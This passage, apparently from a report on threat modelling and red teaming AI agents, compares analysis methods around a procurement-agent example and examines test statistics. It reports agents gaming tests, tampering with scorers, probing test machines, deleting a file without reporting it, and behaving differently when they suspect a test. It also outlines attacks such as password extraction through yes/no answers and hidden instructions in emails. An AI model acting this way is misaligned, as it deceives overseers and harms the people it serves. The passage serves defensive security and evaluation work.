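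Imagining a hostile employee in the model's place helps most where a system looks harmless. Suppose a website uses a language model to judge whether a visitor's joke is funny, and shows the visitor only the verdict, "funny" or "unfunny". The developer has put a password in the model's instructions, where it seems safe. But the visitor can submit a "joke" that tells the model to answer "funny" if its instructions begin with a letter from A to M. Each answer halves the number of possible letters, so the visitor can identify the first letter in five questions and then start on the next. An analyst who asks what a hostile employee could signal with a single word will move the password out of the instructions.

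The rule would stop the procurement agent from releasing payments, as would David C's advice to lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Like least privilege, the rule also protects against accidents. But companies buy such agents to hand over this kind of power, and once a company has decided to break the rule, the method gives little help in choosing which risks to accept.

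### Rewriting STRIDE for AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six letters and change what they stand for. (An unrelated method from 2021 has the same name.)

| STRIDE threat | STRIDE-AI version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A website offers free use of a famous model and records the private code that programmers paste in |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants training examples that make the model misclassify certain inputs |
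| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone switches off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | An attacker questions a medical model repeatedly and reconstructs patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | An attacker writes inputs that take as much computing time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets the model to ignore its safety training |

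The analyst draws the data flows, marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on them, and goes through the table at each boundary. The analyst then draws attack trees for the threats found and scores each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical. Finally, the analyst picks safeguards for the highest-scoring threats.

Taken literally, the new table is narrower than the old one. The procurement agent is threatened by ordinary spoofing, such as a forged supplier email, and by ordinary tampering, such as an altered contract. Neither example involves model impersonation or poisoned training data, so a team would have to use both tables.

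Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and also read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024. They sent it 50 hostile prompts, three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. In their analysis, they identified the emails as a critical risk. After they stripped the formatting codes from incoming text and put markers around each email to show the model that it was data, the success rate fell to 15%.

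This is a real improvement to the chatbot but weak evidence for STRIDE-AI. Both safeguards were already well known, and any team that had heard of prompt injection might have chosen them. Nobody analysed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE, and a conventional analyst would also have drawn a trust boundary where strangers' emails come in. The figures are also rough, since each of the five types of attack had 30 attempts and the 85% reported for one type would be 25.5 successes, which isn't a whole number.

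The method's scoring now rates the risk as medium, but the remaining 15% success rate applies to each attempt. If attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one of ten emails succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, roughly the same as for a single email before the repair. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

### A seventh letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original six threats and adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. This category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, corrupted reasoning and unsafe use of tools.

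The new letter, A, fits poorly with the others because STRIDE's six threats are mostly effects, while prompt injection is a technique. If a hidden instruction makes the procurement agent email its contracts to a stranger, the effect is information disclosure, the I in STRIDE. An analyst could file the attack under A or I, but would still need I to work out what the company could lose. The A does no harm, though, as a reminder to ask about agents at all.

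Bandara and colleagues also automate the analysis. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system and list its threats, and a language model merges the lists. They trained the image models on about 1,200 records built around software-generated diagrams, with the threats labelled. On one example, a model reported only prompt injection before this training. Afterwards it also reported poisoned context and unsafe tool use.

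That shows the model learned to apply the labels it was trained on. The paper describes a significant improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't give figures for how many real threats the system finds or how many false ones it reports. It also doesn't compare the system with human analysts or plain STRIDE. The researchers mention signs of overfitting, where a model partly memorises its training examples and may do worse on new ones.

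A tool like this is itself an AI system that reads other people's material. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) examines the same problem in AI tools that help with hazard analysis by applying that analysis to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include a tampered description that steers the results and a report issued with unresolved errors. A supplier who wanted a weakness to go unnoticed could try hiding an instruction in the documentation that the tool reads.

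### Seven layers

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang introduced through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent into layers and asks what could go wrong in each and how trouble might spread between them. The procurement agent would divide up roughly like this:

| Layer | Procurement agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | Contract repository and memory |
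| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness that runs the model in a loop |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and network |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and test tasks |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions and spending limits |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, finance staff and other agents |

One advantage is that the analyst has to treat the logs and tests as possible targets. They are easy to leave off a data-flow diagram because they aren't part of the agent's task.

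Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network for signs of trouble. They listed ten threats and scored each by multiplying its likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, all rated from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion got the maximum score of 27. They then tested two of the ten threats.

In one test, they replayed a recorded flood of network traffic at 10,000 packets a second. The time between updates to the agent's dashboard grew from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. (Elsewhere the paper gives the increase as about 13 times, which would be far more serious.) In the other, they manually inserted 20 false records of severe attacks into the agent's history file. The agent then assessed the network as under heavy threat and recorded traffic for much longer than usual, which produced huge files and slowed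 detection.

Both attacks worked, but they fit existing STRIDE categories. The flood is denial of service, and the edited file is tampering with a data store. The paper argues that STRIDE can't handle an agent's reasoning and planning, yet neither test required an analyst to go beyond it. MAESTRO did help explain how the false records led to resource exhaustion in another layer.

Analysts can also disagree about which layer a threat belongs to. The same paper assigns manipulation of the agent's memory mainly to the foundation model in one table and to the agent framework in another. It also moves supply-chain attacks from security and compliance to data operations. These differences matter little if analysts use the layers only as reminders, but if a company gives each layer to a different team, a threat could end up with no team responsible for it.

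### Catalogues of attacks

Catalogues collect known problems, so a team doesn't have to think of everything afresh. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, publishes a list of ten risks for language-model applications, with a 2025 edition, and a separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The agent list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, failures that cascade from one agent to another, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. MITRE ATLAS instead catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, as MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue does for conventional intrusions.

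The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models may miss attacks that only agents face, because both concentrate on weaknesses of the models. The agencies don't mention OWASP's list for agents in this warning, although they include it in their suggested reading.

A catalogue can't replace a diagram either, because a team still has to go through its own system and decide where each entry applies. Neither ATLAS nor OWASP's list for language models sets out a procedure for this assessment, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out. "Poisoned memory" might be the worst threat to one company's agent and irrelevant to an agent that stores nothing between sessions.

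### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, and engineers use it in aviation and for self-driving cars. Fault trees and similar methods trace an accident to a part that broke. STPA also covers accidents in which every part worked as its designers intended and the combination was dangerous. For the procurement agent, an analyst would proceed like this:

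1. **Name the losses.** The company pays money it doesn't owe, or it runs out of supplies.
2. **Name the hazards**, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One is that a payment is about to leave without a matching contract and delivery.
3. **Turn each hazard into a constraint.** No payment may leave unless it matches a contract and a delivery.
4. **Draw the control structure**, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The purchasing manager instructs the agent, and the agent instructs the payment system. Delivery records and bank statements come back.
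5. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each order in turn and asks how giving it, or not giving it, could create a hazard.
6. **Write loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the analyst asks why it might happen and adds constraints to prevent it.

STPA has four standard questions for finding unsafe control actions. Applied to the order "approve this payment", they give:

| Question | Possible unsafe action |
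|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't give the order? | An honest supplier goes unpaid and stops delivering |
| What if it does? | The company pays an invoice it doesn't owe |
| What if the order comes too early, too late or out of sequence? | The agent pays before anyone has confirmed a new bank account |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | Monthly payments continue after the contract ends |

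Only the second row resembles a typical security threat, and even there the analyst hasn't assumed an attacker. The invoice might be a forgery, or the agent might have invented a price increase. Both belong in the loss scenarios, and the constraint that each payment must match a contract and a delivery protects against both.

The control structure also makes delays visible. Suppose the manager can cancel any payment and reviews the list every evening, but the bank sends payments every hour. Most payments will have gone out before the manager sees them, even though the manager, the agent and the bank are all doing their jobs. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* about AI companies that use coding agents internally, where monitoring with a 30-minute delay may be too slow to keep up with the agents.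 A data-flow diagram would show the manager's connection to the payment system but might not show how late the manager uses it.

STPA depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which let others inspect the analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for them. An analyst who overlooks a loss in the first step will probably miss the hazards that lead to it.

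The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA, along with its security version (STPA-Sec) and a related method for investigating incidents (CAST), because an agent's security risks often emerge from interactions between components. They make the recommendation in a discussion of future risks and offer no worked example or evidence that STPA finds more. In an appendix, they tell organisations to do threat modelling with conventional catalogues such as ATT&CK before bringing in agents, so they evidently want STPA used in addition to the older methods.

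### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hazard analysis can lead to rules that software enforces. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. The user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the medical appointment.

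There was no attacker, and the agent had permission to use all three tools. An analyst using STRIDE could still have found the problem, because STRIDE includes information disclosure, which applies to any outgoing email. But the analyst would have had to consider that the intended recipient might learn too much, which is easy to forget when thinking about eavesdroppers.

Doshi and colleagues use an adapted version of STPA in which they first list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values. They then define a loss as harm to something on that list. For example, a leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late message is a loss because the other people at a meeting value prompt notice. Finally, they identify which behaviour could cause each loss and write a requirement to prevent it.

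A requirement such as "do not include private information" is too vague for software to enforce, so they rewrite their two requirements as precise rules:

- Details of an event are private to the people attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must email every attendee immediately afterwards.

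Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so the privacy rule blocks the email that reveals it. Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs, using labels much as CaMeL does. It could forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Users would then be asked only when a real loss is possible, which should make them less likely to click "yes" without reading.

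The two rules conflict if read strictly. The agent moved Bob's meeting because of the medical appointment, so even the fact that it moved derives from private information. The privacy rule would forbid an email that the notification rule requires. Doshi and colleagues handle this by letting the user approve the release of private information. A designer therefore has to decide what Bob may infer from a changed meeting. Software cannot make that decision because it depends on what people expect.

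The researchers checked their design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that violates a stated requirement. Without the design's rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify people.

This proof covers only a small model of the agent and sequences up to the chosen length, and it assumes that every label is correct. The labels would have to come from the tools, so Doshi and colleagues propose that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, require each tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. In January 2026, they were still planning the program that would intercept real tool calls, as well as tests of how many risky actions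 the rules would catch and how often they would interrupt users.

### Both approaches on the procurement agent

The table below compares the questions each approach would prompt an analyst to ask. The comparison is a judgement based on how the developers describe their methods, and a good analyst could do better with either.

| Failure | Would a longer threat list lead to it? | Would STPA lead to it? |
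|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email hides an instruction to pay | Yes, as prompt injection | Yes, as a payment not owed, but the analyst must already know the technique to explain it |
| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool | Yes, as tool misuse or a supply-chain attack | Only if the control structure includes the tool |
| A rival tricks the agent into revealing contract prices | Yes, as information disclosure | Only if leaked prices are among the losses |
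| The agent invents a price increase | OWASP's list for language models covers false output; STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE have no obvious place for it | Yes, as a payment not owed |
| The agent delays payment until an honest supplier gives up | Probably not, unless an attacker caused the delay | Yes, as an order that is missing or late |
| Suppliers stop believing the company's genuine emails | Probably not | Only if somebody names this as a loss |

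The attack catalogues contain knowledge about attacks that STPA lacks. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could use STPA to find that a wrong payment would be serious without learning how easily a stranger could cause one. STPA is better at finding failures that involve no attacker, especially those where the agent doesn't do something it should. A team could sensibly use STPA to decide what must not happen and a catalogue to fill in the loss scenarios.

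Neither approach would reliably lead an analyst to identify the damaged trust in the last row. Aydin's CIA+TA would at least prompt the analyst to consider trust, because it adds trust and autonomy to the things worth protecting.

### What comparisons exist?

The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets shopping agents pay using digitally signed authorisations. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the protocol with MAESTRO and catalogued 48 threats, rating eight of them high in at least one way of deploying it.

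One attack they demonstrated would also work for a dishonest supplier. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. The merchant states in its catalogue that such a purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80. A second agent is meant to catch such discrepancies, but an update to its prompt has made it accept deviations that the circumstances seem to justify. The user sees no warning, believes the merchant's explanation and approves the higher limit, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid because the deception happened before anyone signed.

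To see whether STRIDE would have found the same threats, the researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that does STRIDE analysis with a language model. They ran it once for each of five versions of the system and got 124 threat descriptions. Another AI model matched these to the catalogue, and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

| Type of threat | In the catalogue | STRIDE-GPT found fully or partly |
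|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent reads or authorises | 10 | 6 |
| Faking someone's authority | 9 | 8 |
| Subverting suppliers and sources of trust | 13 | 9 |
| Confusing the state of a transaction | 9 | 6 |
| Leaving nobody accountable | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 32 |

STRIDE-GPT found two-thirds of the threats in the catalogue, 19 fully and 13 in part, and none outside it. Two outside reviewers with security experience judged that the 16 it missed were valid and distinct. STRIDE-GPT did best on faked authority, which is close to spoofing, one of STRIDE's original categories, and worst on accountability.

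This is some evidence that MAESTRO finds more, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers built the MAESTRO catalogue through a long analysis of the protocol, whereas STRIDE-GPT had five automatic runs. A second run might have found different threats. More importantly, STRIDE-GPT was scored against the MAESTRO catalogue. If a skilled team had spent as long analysing the protocol with STRIDE, five quick runs of an automated MAESTRO tool might also have missed a third of the threats on that team's list.

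The comparison may also overstate STRIDE's performance. STRIDE-GPT ran on GPT-5.3, which had presumably been trained on a great deal of writing about attacks on AI agents, so its results don't show what someone without that knowledge would find using the six categories. It also received the same account of the protocol's stages and security properties that the researchers had used for their catalogue. Most of the 48 threats remain theoretical, since the demonstrations covered only the eight rated high. The researchers ran these on a system they had built themselves because no complete public one existed.

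LINDDUN is a checklist of seven categories of privacy threat, similar to STRIDE for security. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended it for generative AI and used the extended version to analyse an assistant made up of several agents. They found 98 threats, only nine of which depended on the new AI-specific categories. They conclude that refining an established method is better than building a new one.

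The figure supports those who want continuity, but less strongly than it first appears. The old categories had room for 89 of the threats, but we can't tell whether an analyst with only the old checklist would have thought of them, because the people doing the analysis had the extended version, with its 100 new examples. A count also treats all threats as equally serious. The new categories include interference with people's decisions and invented personal data that people take to be accurate, both of which are close to the failures that STRIDE handles worst.

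No published trial appears to have compared plain STRIDE with an extended method by giving comparable teams the same AI system and counting how many real failures each team predicted. One may exist, since new research is appearing quickly. Without such a trial, a company has good reasons to borrow questions from the new methods but little basis for claiming that any of them outperforms STRIDE used by a competent team.

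### A trial that could settle it

*Beyond Automation* (2026) shows that such a trial is feasible. It examined whether language models help human penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The study paired 40 participants by experience, randomly assigned one of each pair to each condition, and gave them eight hours on the same system. It used fixed rules to decide what counted as a separate finding.

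A trial of threat modelling could copy much of this. Teams would receive the design of a real agent, such as a purchasing agent, and the same number of hours. Some would use plain STRIDE, others STRIDE with an AI catalogue, and others STPA. Every team would first get the same short course on how agents work and how people attack them. Otherwise, a team using a new method might do better only because its training had mentioned prompt injection.

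The threats used to score the methods must be identified independently of them. One way to do this is to seal the teams' reports, then run the agent for several months while testers attack it and staff use it normally. Judges who don't know which method each team used would compare the reports with the failures that occurred. They would also count predicted threats that proved impossible, because a team could otherwise win by listing every threat it could think of.

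The number of teams matters, since analysts differ so much. Suppose that STRIDE teams predict half of the failures on average, that the researchers want to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, and that teams using the same method typically differ from their average by 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams per method is about

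n = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 10)² ≈ 35

With three methods and teams of three, that means more than 300 people. A study with twenty teams per method could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Pairing teams by experience would somewhat reduce the number needed, but the cost of such a study probably explains why developers of new methods prefer to publish case studies.

The trial should include both beginners and experts. A longer checklist might help beginners a lot without helping experienced analysts find anything new, and a single average across the two groups could hide both results.

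A company can collect weaker evidence with almost no extra work. Each time its agent fails, in testing or in use, the company can check whether the threat model had predicted the failure and, if not, whether another method would have prompted the right question. Hindsight will make the second judgement too generous to the other method. The share of failures that the threat model predicted is harder to manipulate, though it also depends on how thoroughly the testers look for failures.

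## What can red teaming show about a system whose behaviour varies?

A threat model lists failures that a team thinks are possible. To find out which of them happen, many teams use red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system before real attackers do. The closest practice in ordinary security is penetration testing, which usually produces a list of flaws and the steps to reproduce each one. Red teaming an AI system more often produces a rate, such as "the agent paid the forged invoice in 6 of 200 runs".

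### Flaws and proportions

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team since 2021. In one, the testers found a conventional software flaw, of a kind penetration testers could find well before generative AI. An AI video service relied on an outdated component, and a specially made video file could make that component fetch material from the internal network. The developers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network.

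In another operation, the team examined whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women. The testers wrote prompts that mentioned people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the images by hand. Such a test measures the proportion of men and women across many images, because no single image is a flaw when plenty of secretaries are women. If the proportion is skewed, there is no line of code to correct.

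Bullwinkel and colleagues write that even when an answer seems plainly harmful, testers may not know how often the same prompt or a similar one would produce it again, or why the prompt worked. They add that without a detailed policy, people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful at all. Traditional vulnerabilities, by contrast, are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity.

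Repairs are also less final, because they can introduce new risks or move a failure somewhere else. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds, partly because of the risk of introducing new problems. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security firm Dreadnode had 22 models attempt 23 hacking exercises. When the models were given no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved some, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest anti-cheating prompt reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test, so a tester who watched only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

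Four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. That result is less certain, because the 1,518 runs include only one attempt for each combination of model, task and prompt. Each model's cheating rate under a given prompt is therefore based on 23 runs, and a small increase could be due to chance.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the procurement agent fails in a fraction p of runs, independently each time. The chance that n runs all come out clean is

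(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 0.3%, fewer than one in 20 batches of 1,000 runs would finish without a failure. A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the upper bound to about 0.47%.

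Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If each run took a minute and cost ten cents, the test would cost $300,000 and take 50 hours with 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel. A large company could afford that once, but it would have to start again whenever the provider replaced the model, and arguably whenever anyone edited the prompt.

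Teams can easily misuse the rule by testing until they pass. At a true failure rate of 0.3%, about one batch in 20 will show no failures by luck. A team that finds a failure, adjusts the prompt and runs another batch will eventually get a clean one, even if the adjustments had no effect. The team should decide in advance which batch will count.

The runs also have to be independent. If a team sends ten prompts 100 times each, and success depends mostly on the prompt, the effective n is closer to ten than to 1,000. The approximation is poor for an n that small, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a bound of 26% when n is 10.

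Even a valid bound limits only the average failure rate over the range of inputs the team sampled from. Suppose one wording in a million always makes the agent pay a false invoice and no other wording does. A team that draws 1,000 wordings at random has a one-in-1,000 chance of including the bad one, so it will almost certainly report a clean result. Its bound of 0.3% will be correct, since the true average is far lower, but an attacker who finds the bad wording will succeed every time.

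### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, shows how far apart the two figures can be. It examines 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or against automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

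Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one, using general-purpose search methods and an online contest with more than 500 people. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. Against two of them, known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. NIST's hijacking study had found a similar jump for an undefended agent, so defences that seemed strong had provided less protection than their developers thought.

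The 90% figure has limits. The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, as cryptographers do, and deliberately did not measure how much effort each defence took to break. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a careful company would use several together. They consider a defence robust only if no adaptive attack defeats it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have a more commercial standard. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, and they expect prompt injection to become mostly manageable, as older memory flaws did. Their standard seems right for an agent that sorts newsletters. It is less reassuring for an agent that can release large payments, particularly now that software can do the attacker's work cheaply.

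Public contests are one way to get adaptive attackers. In spring 2025, participants in a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). Yet every model failed at least once, as The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

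Such rates depend on who is attacking. In one set of contest figures on the tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 people ever broke a model, though many of the rest may not have tried for long. If a company had picked two of the 4,508 at random as its red team, more likely than not neither would have broken a model.

### What can 25 scenarios support?

Gray Swan launched the tracker at the start of December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the results, from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

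| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a company choosing an agent has good reason to consider these figures. The ranking of models with similar scores is much less certain. Each figure is an average across 25 scenarios, set in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated 4% of the time in all of them. Repeating the runs improves the estimate for each scenario but adds no new scenarios.

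If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of office work, a model that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to 11% of such situations, by the exact formula. The published uncertainty is also wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, according to Faisal. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because every model faced the same scenarios and a harsh selection would have made them all look worse.

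The 25 also aren't a random sample. Gray Swan's researchers wrote them and keep them private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from judging how well they represent a purchasing department. Task difficulty may matter most, since the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, perhaps because they could no longer solve them honestly. It also found that simple changes to the test environment removed about 88% of the cheating without reducing the number of tasks completed, which suggests that a company can lower the rate without changing models.

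Unclear rules affect the figures too. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked a pre-GPT-6.2 version of OpenAI's Astra to play chess so that the testers could measure "your ability". The model used a chess program available on the computer in all 20 games and never mentioned doing so. When Hoang added a definition saying that the moves had to come from the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. That result is compatible with a rate as high as 45%, which is still far below 20 out of 20. The original test therefore partly measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase, which is still useful to know because managers often write ambiguous instructions.

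Somebody also has to decide which runs count as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. When cheating is rare, a few misjudged runs are enough to distort a ranking. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would appear to cheat in 1% of runs, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's published rate. Efroni plants a known shortcut in each task so that software can detect whether an agent took it, although this presumably misses any shortcut that nobody planted.

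A model with a low cheating rate can still be unsafe in other respects. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's prompt-injection test. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### Models that recognise a test

All these figures come from tests, but a company wants to know how a system behaves in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Given one record of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three companies' model families,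 the newest model did best. The best overall was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so today's models are probably better at recognising tests.

That experiment shows what models can do when asked, but not how often they consider, unprompted, that they might be in a test, or whether they behave differently as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that some do. In work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo, suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.

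They define the evaluation differential, ED, as the gap between a model's behaviour in test-like settings and in ordinary ones:

ED = rate in tests − rate in use

Suppose a model schemes against its operators in 5% of test runs, and the developer has promised to keep the rate in use below 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, then ED = −20, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the developer has broken the promise while appearing to keep it. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. Reporting a single average across realistic and artificial scenarios would not help either, since a model that misbehaves in every realistic scenario and no artificial one can get the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

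The size and direction of the gap are hard to predict. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the model could have been more suspicious when the danger was more obvious. In one episode it reasoned that refusing to pour something might be correct, decided that the test probably required it to pour, and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a model's awareness of tests had effects in different directions, depending on the model. A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, although in the UK AI Security Institute's replay, evidence that the target was real did not stop the attacks.

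The problem weakens some conclusions much more than others. If a red team gets the procurement agent to release a false payment, that shows the agent can do so, whatever it inferred about its surroundings. A claim that it rarely does so is much less certain. Successful attacks are therefore stronger evidence than clean results, which is a difficulty for companies that want to use red teaming to show that a product is safe.

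Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same tasks in both kinds of setting, measuring the gap, and limiting the published claim accordingly. This is impossible for scenarios that exist only as tests. But a company that buys an agent may be better placed to do this than the laboratory that built the model, because it has years of real supplier emails and contracts. It can run a copy of the agent on these, with payments switched off, and compare the results with logs of the agent's actual work.

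### Testing the people around the agent

Socio-technical red teaming involves attackers and researchers, but also people who know the work or would be harmed by the system's failures. It tests the organisation as well as the software.

Microsoft's team uses AI models to judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but has had to ask specialists about fields like medicine. An experienced buyer testing the procurement agent might notice that a polite email to a supplier had accepted a change to the contract, which most security testers would miss. Suppliers could test the agent too, since they go unpaid when it wrongly rejects an invoice.

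Red teaming can also test how a system responds to users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues had testers play people in distress, including someone grieving and someone thinking of self-harm, in conversations of many turns. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. They argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, yet most research assumes an attacker.

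Testing with single prompts would miss failures that develop only over long interactions. The customer service agent that learned to grant refunds behaved well for about 50 rounds before it went wrong, and Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, Faisal reports.

An organisational test might not require the agent to produce any bad output. The testers could slip an invented price increase into the finance department's queue on the busiest day of the month and see whether anyone opens the contract to check it. They could also ask the manager on duty at night to stop the agent, and time how long it takes. This might reveal that the alarm goes to someone who has left the company, which testing the model would not show.

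Tests with people are slow, though, and produce few independent results. If 20 buyers each spend a day with the agent and none of them finds a failure, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. These tests are valuable because they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure. Once a buyer has found that the agent accepts contract changes by accident, software can generate thousands of similar emails to estimate how often it happens. Microsoft divides the work roughly this way, using people to discover new kinds of harm and automation to cover more cases and estimate rates.

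### Is it a show of safety?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and concluded that it was unclear what AI red teaming means or what part it could play in regulation. They accept that red teaming can be useful, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

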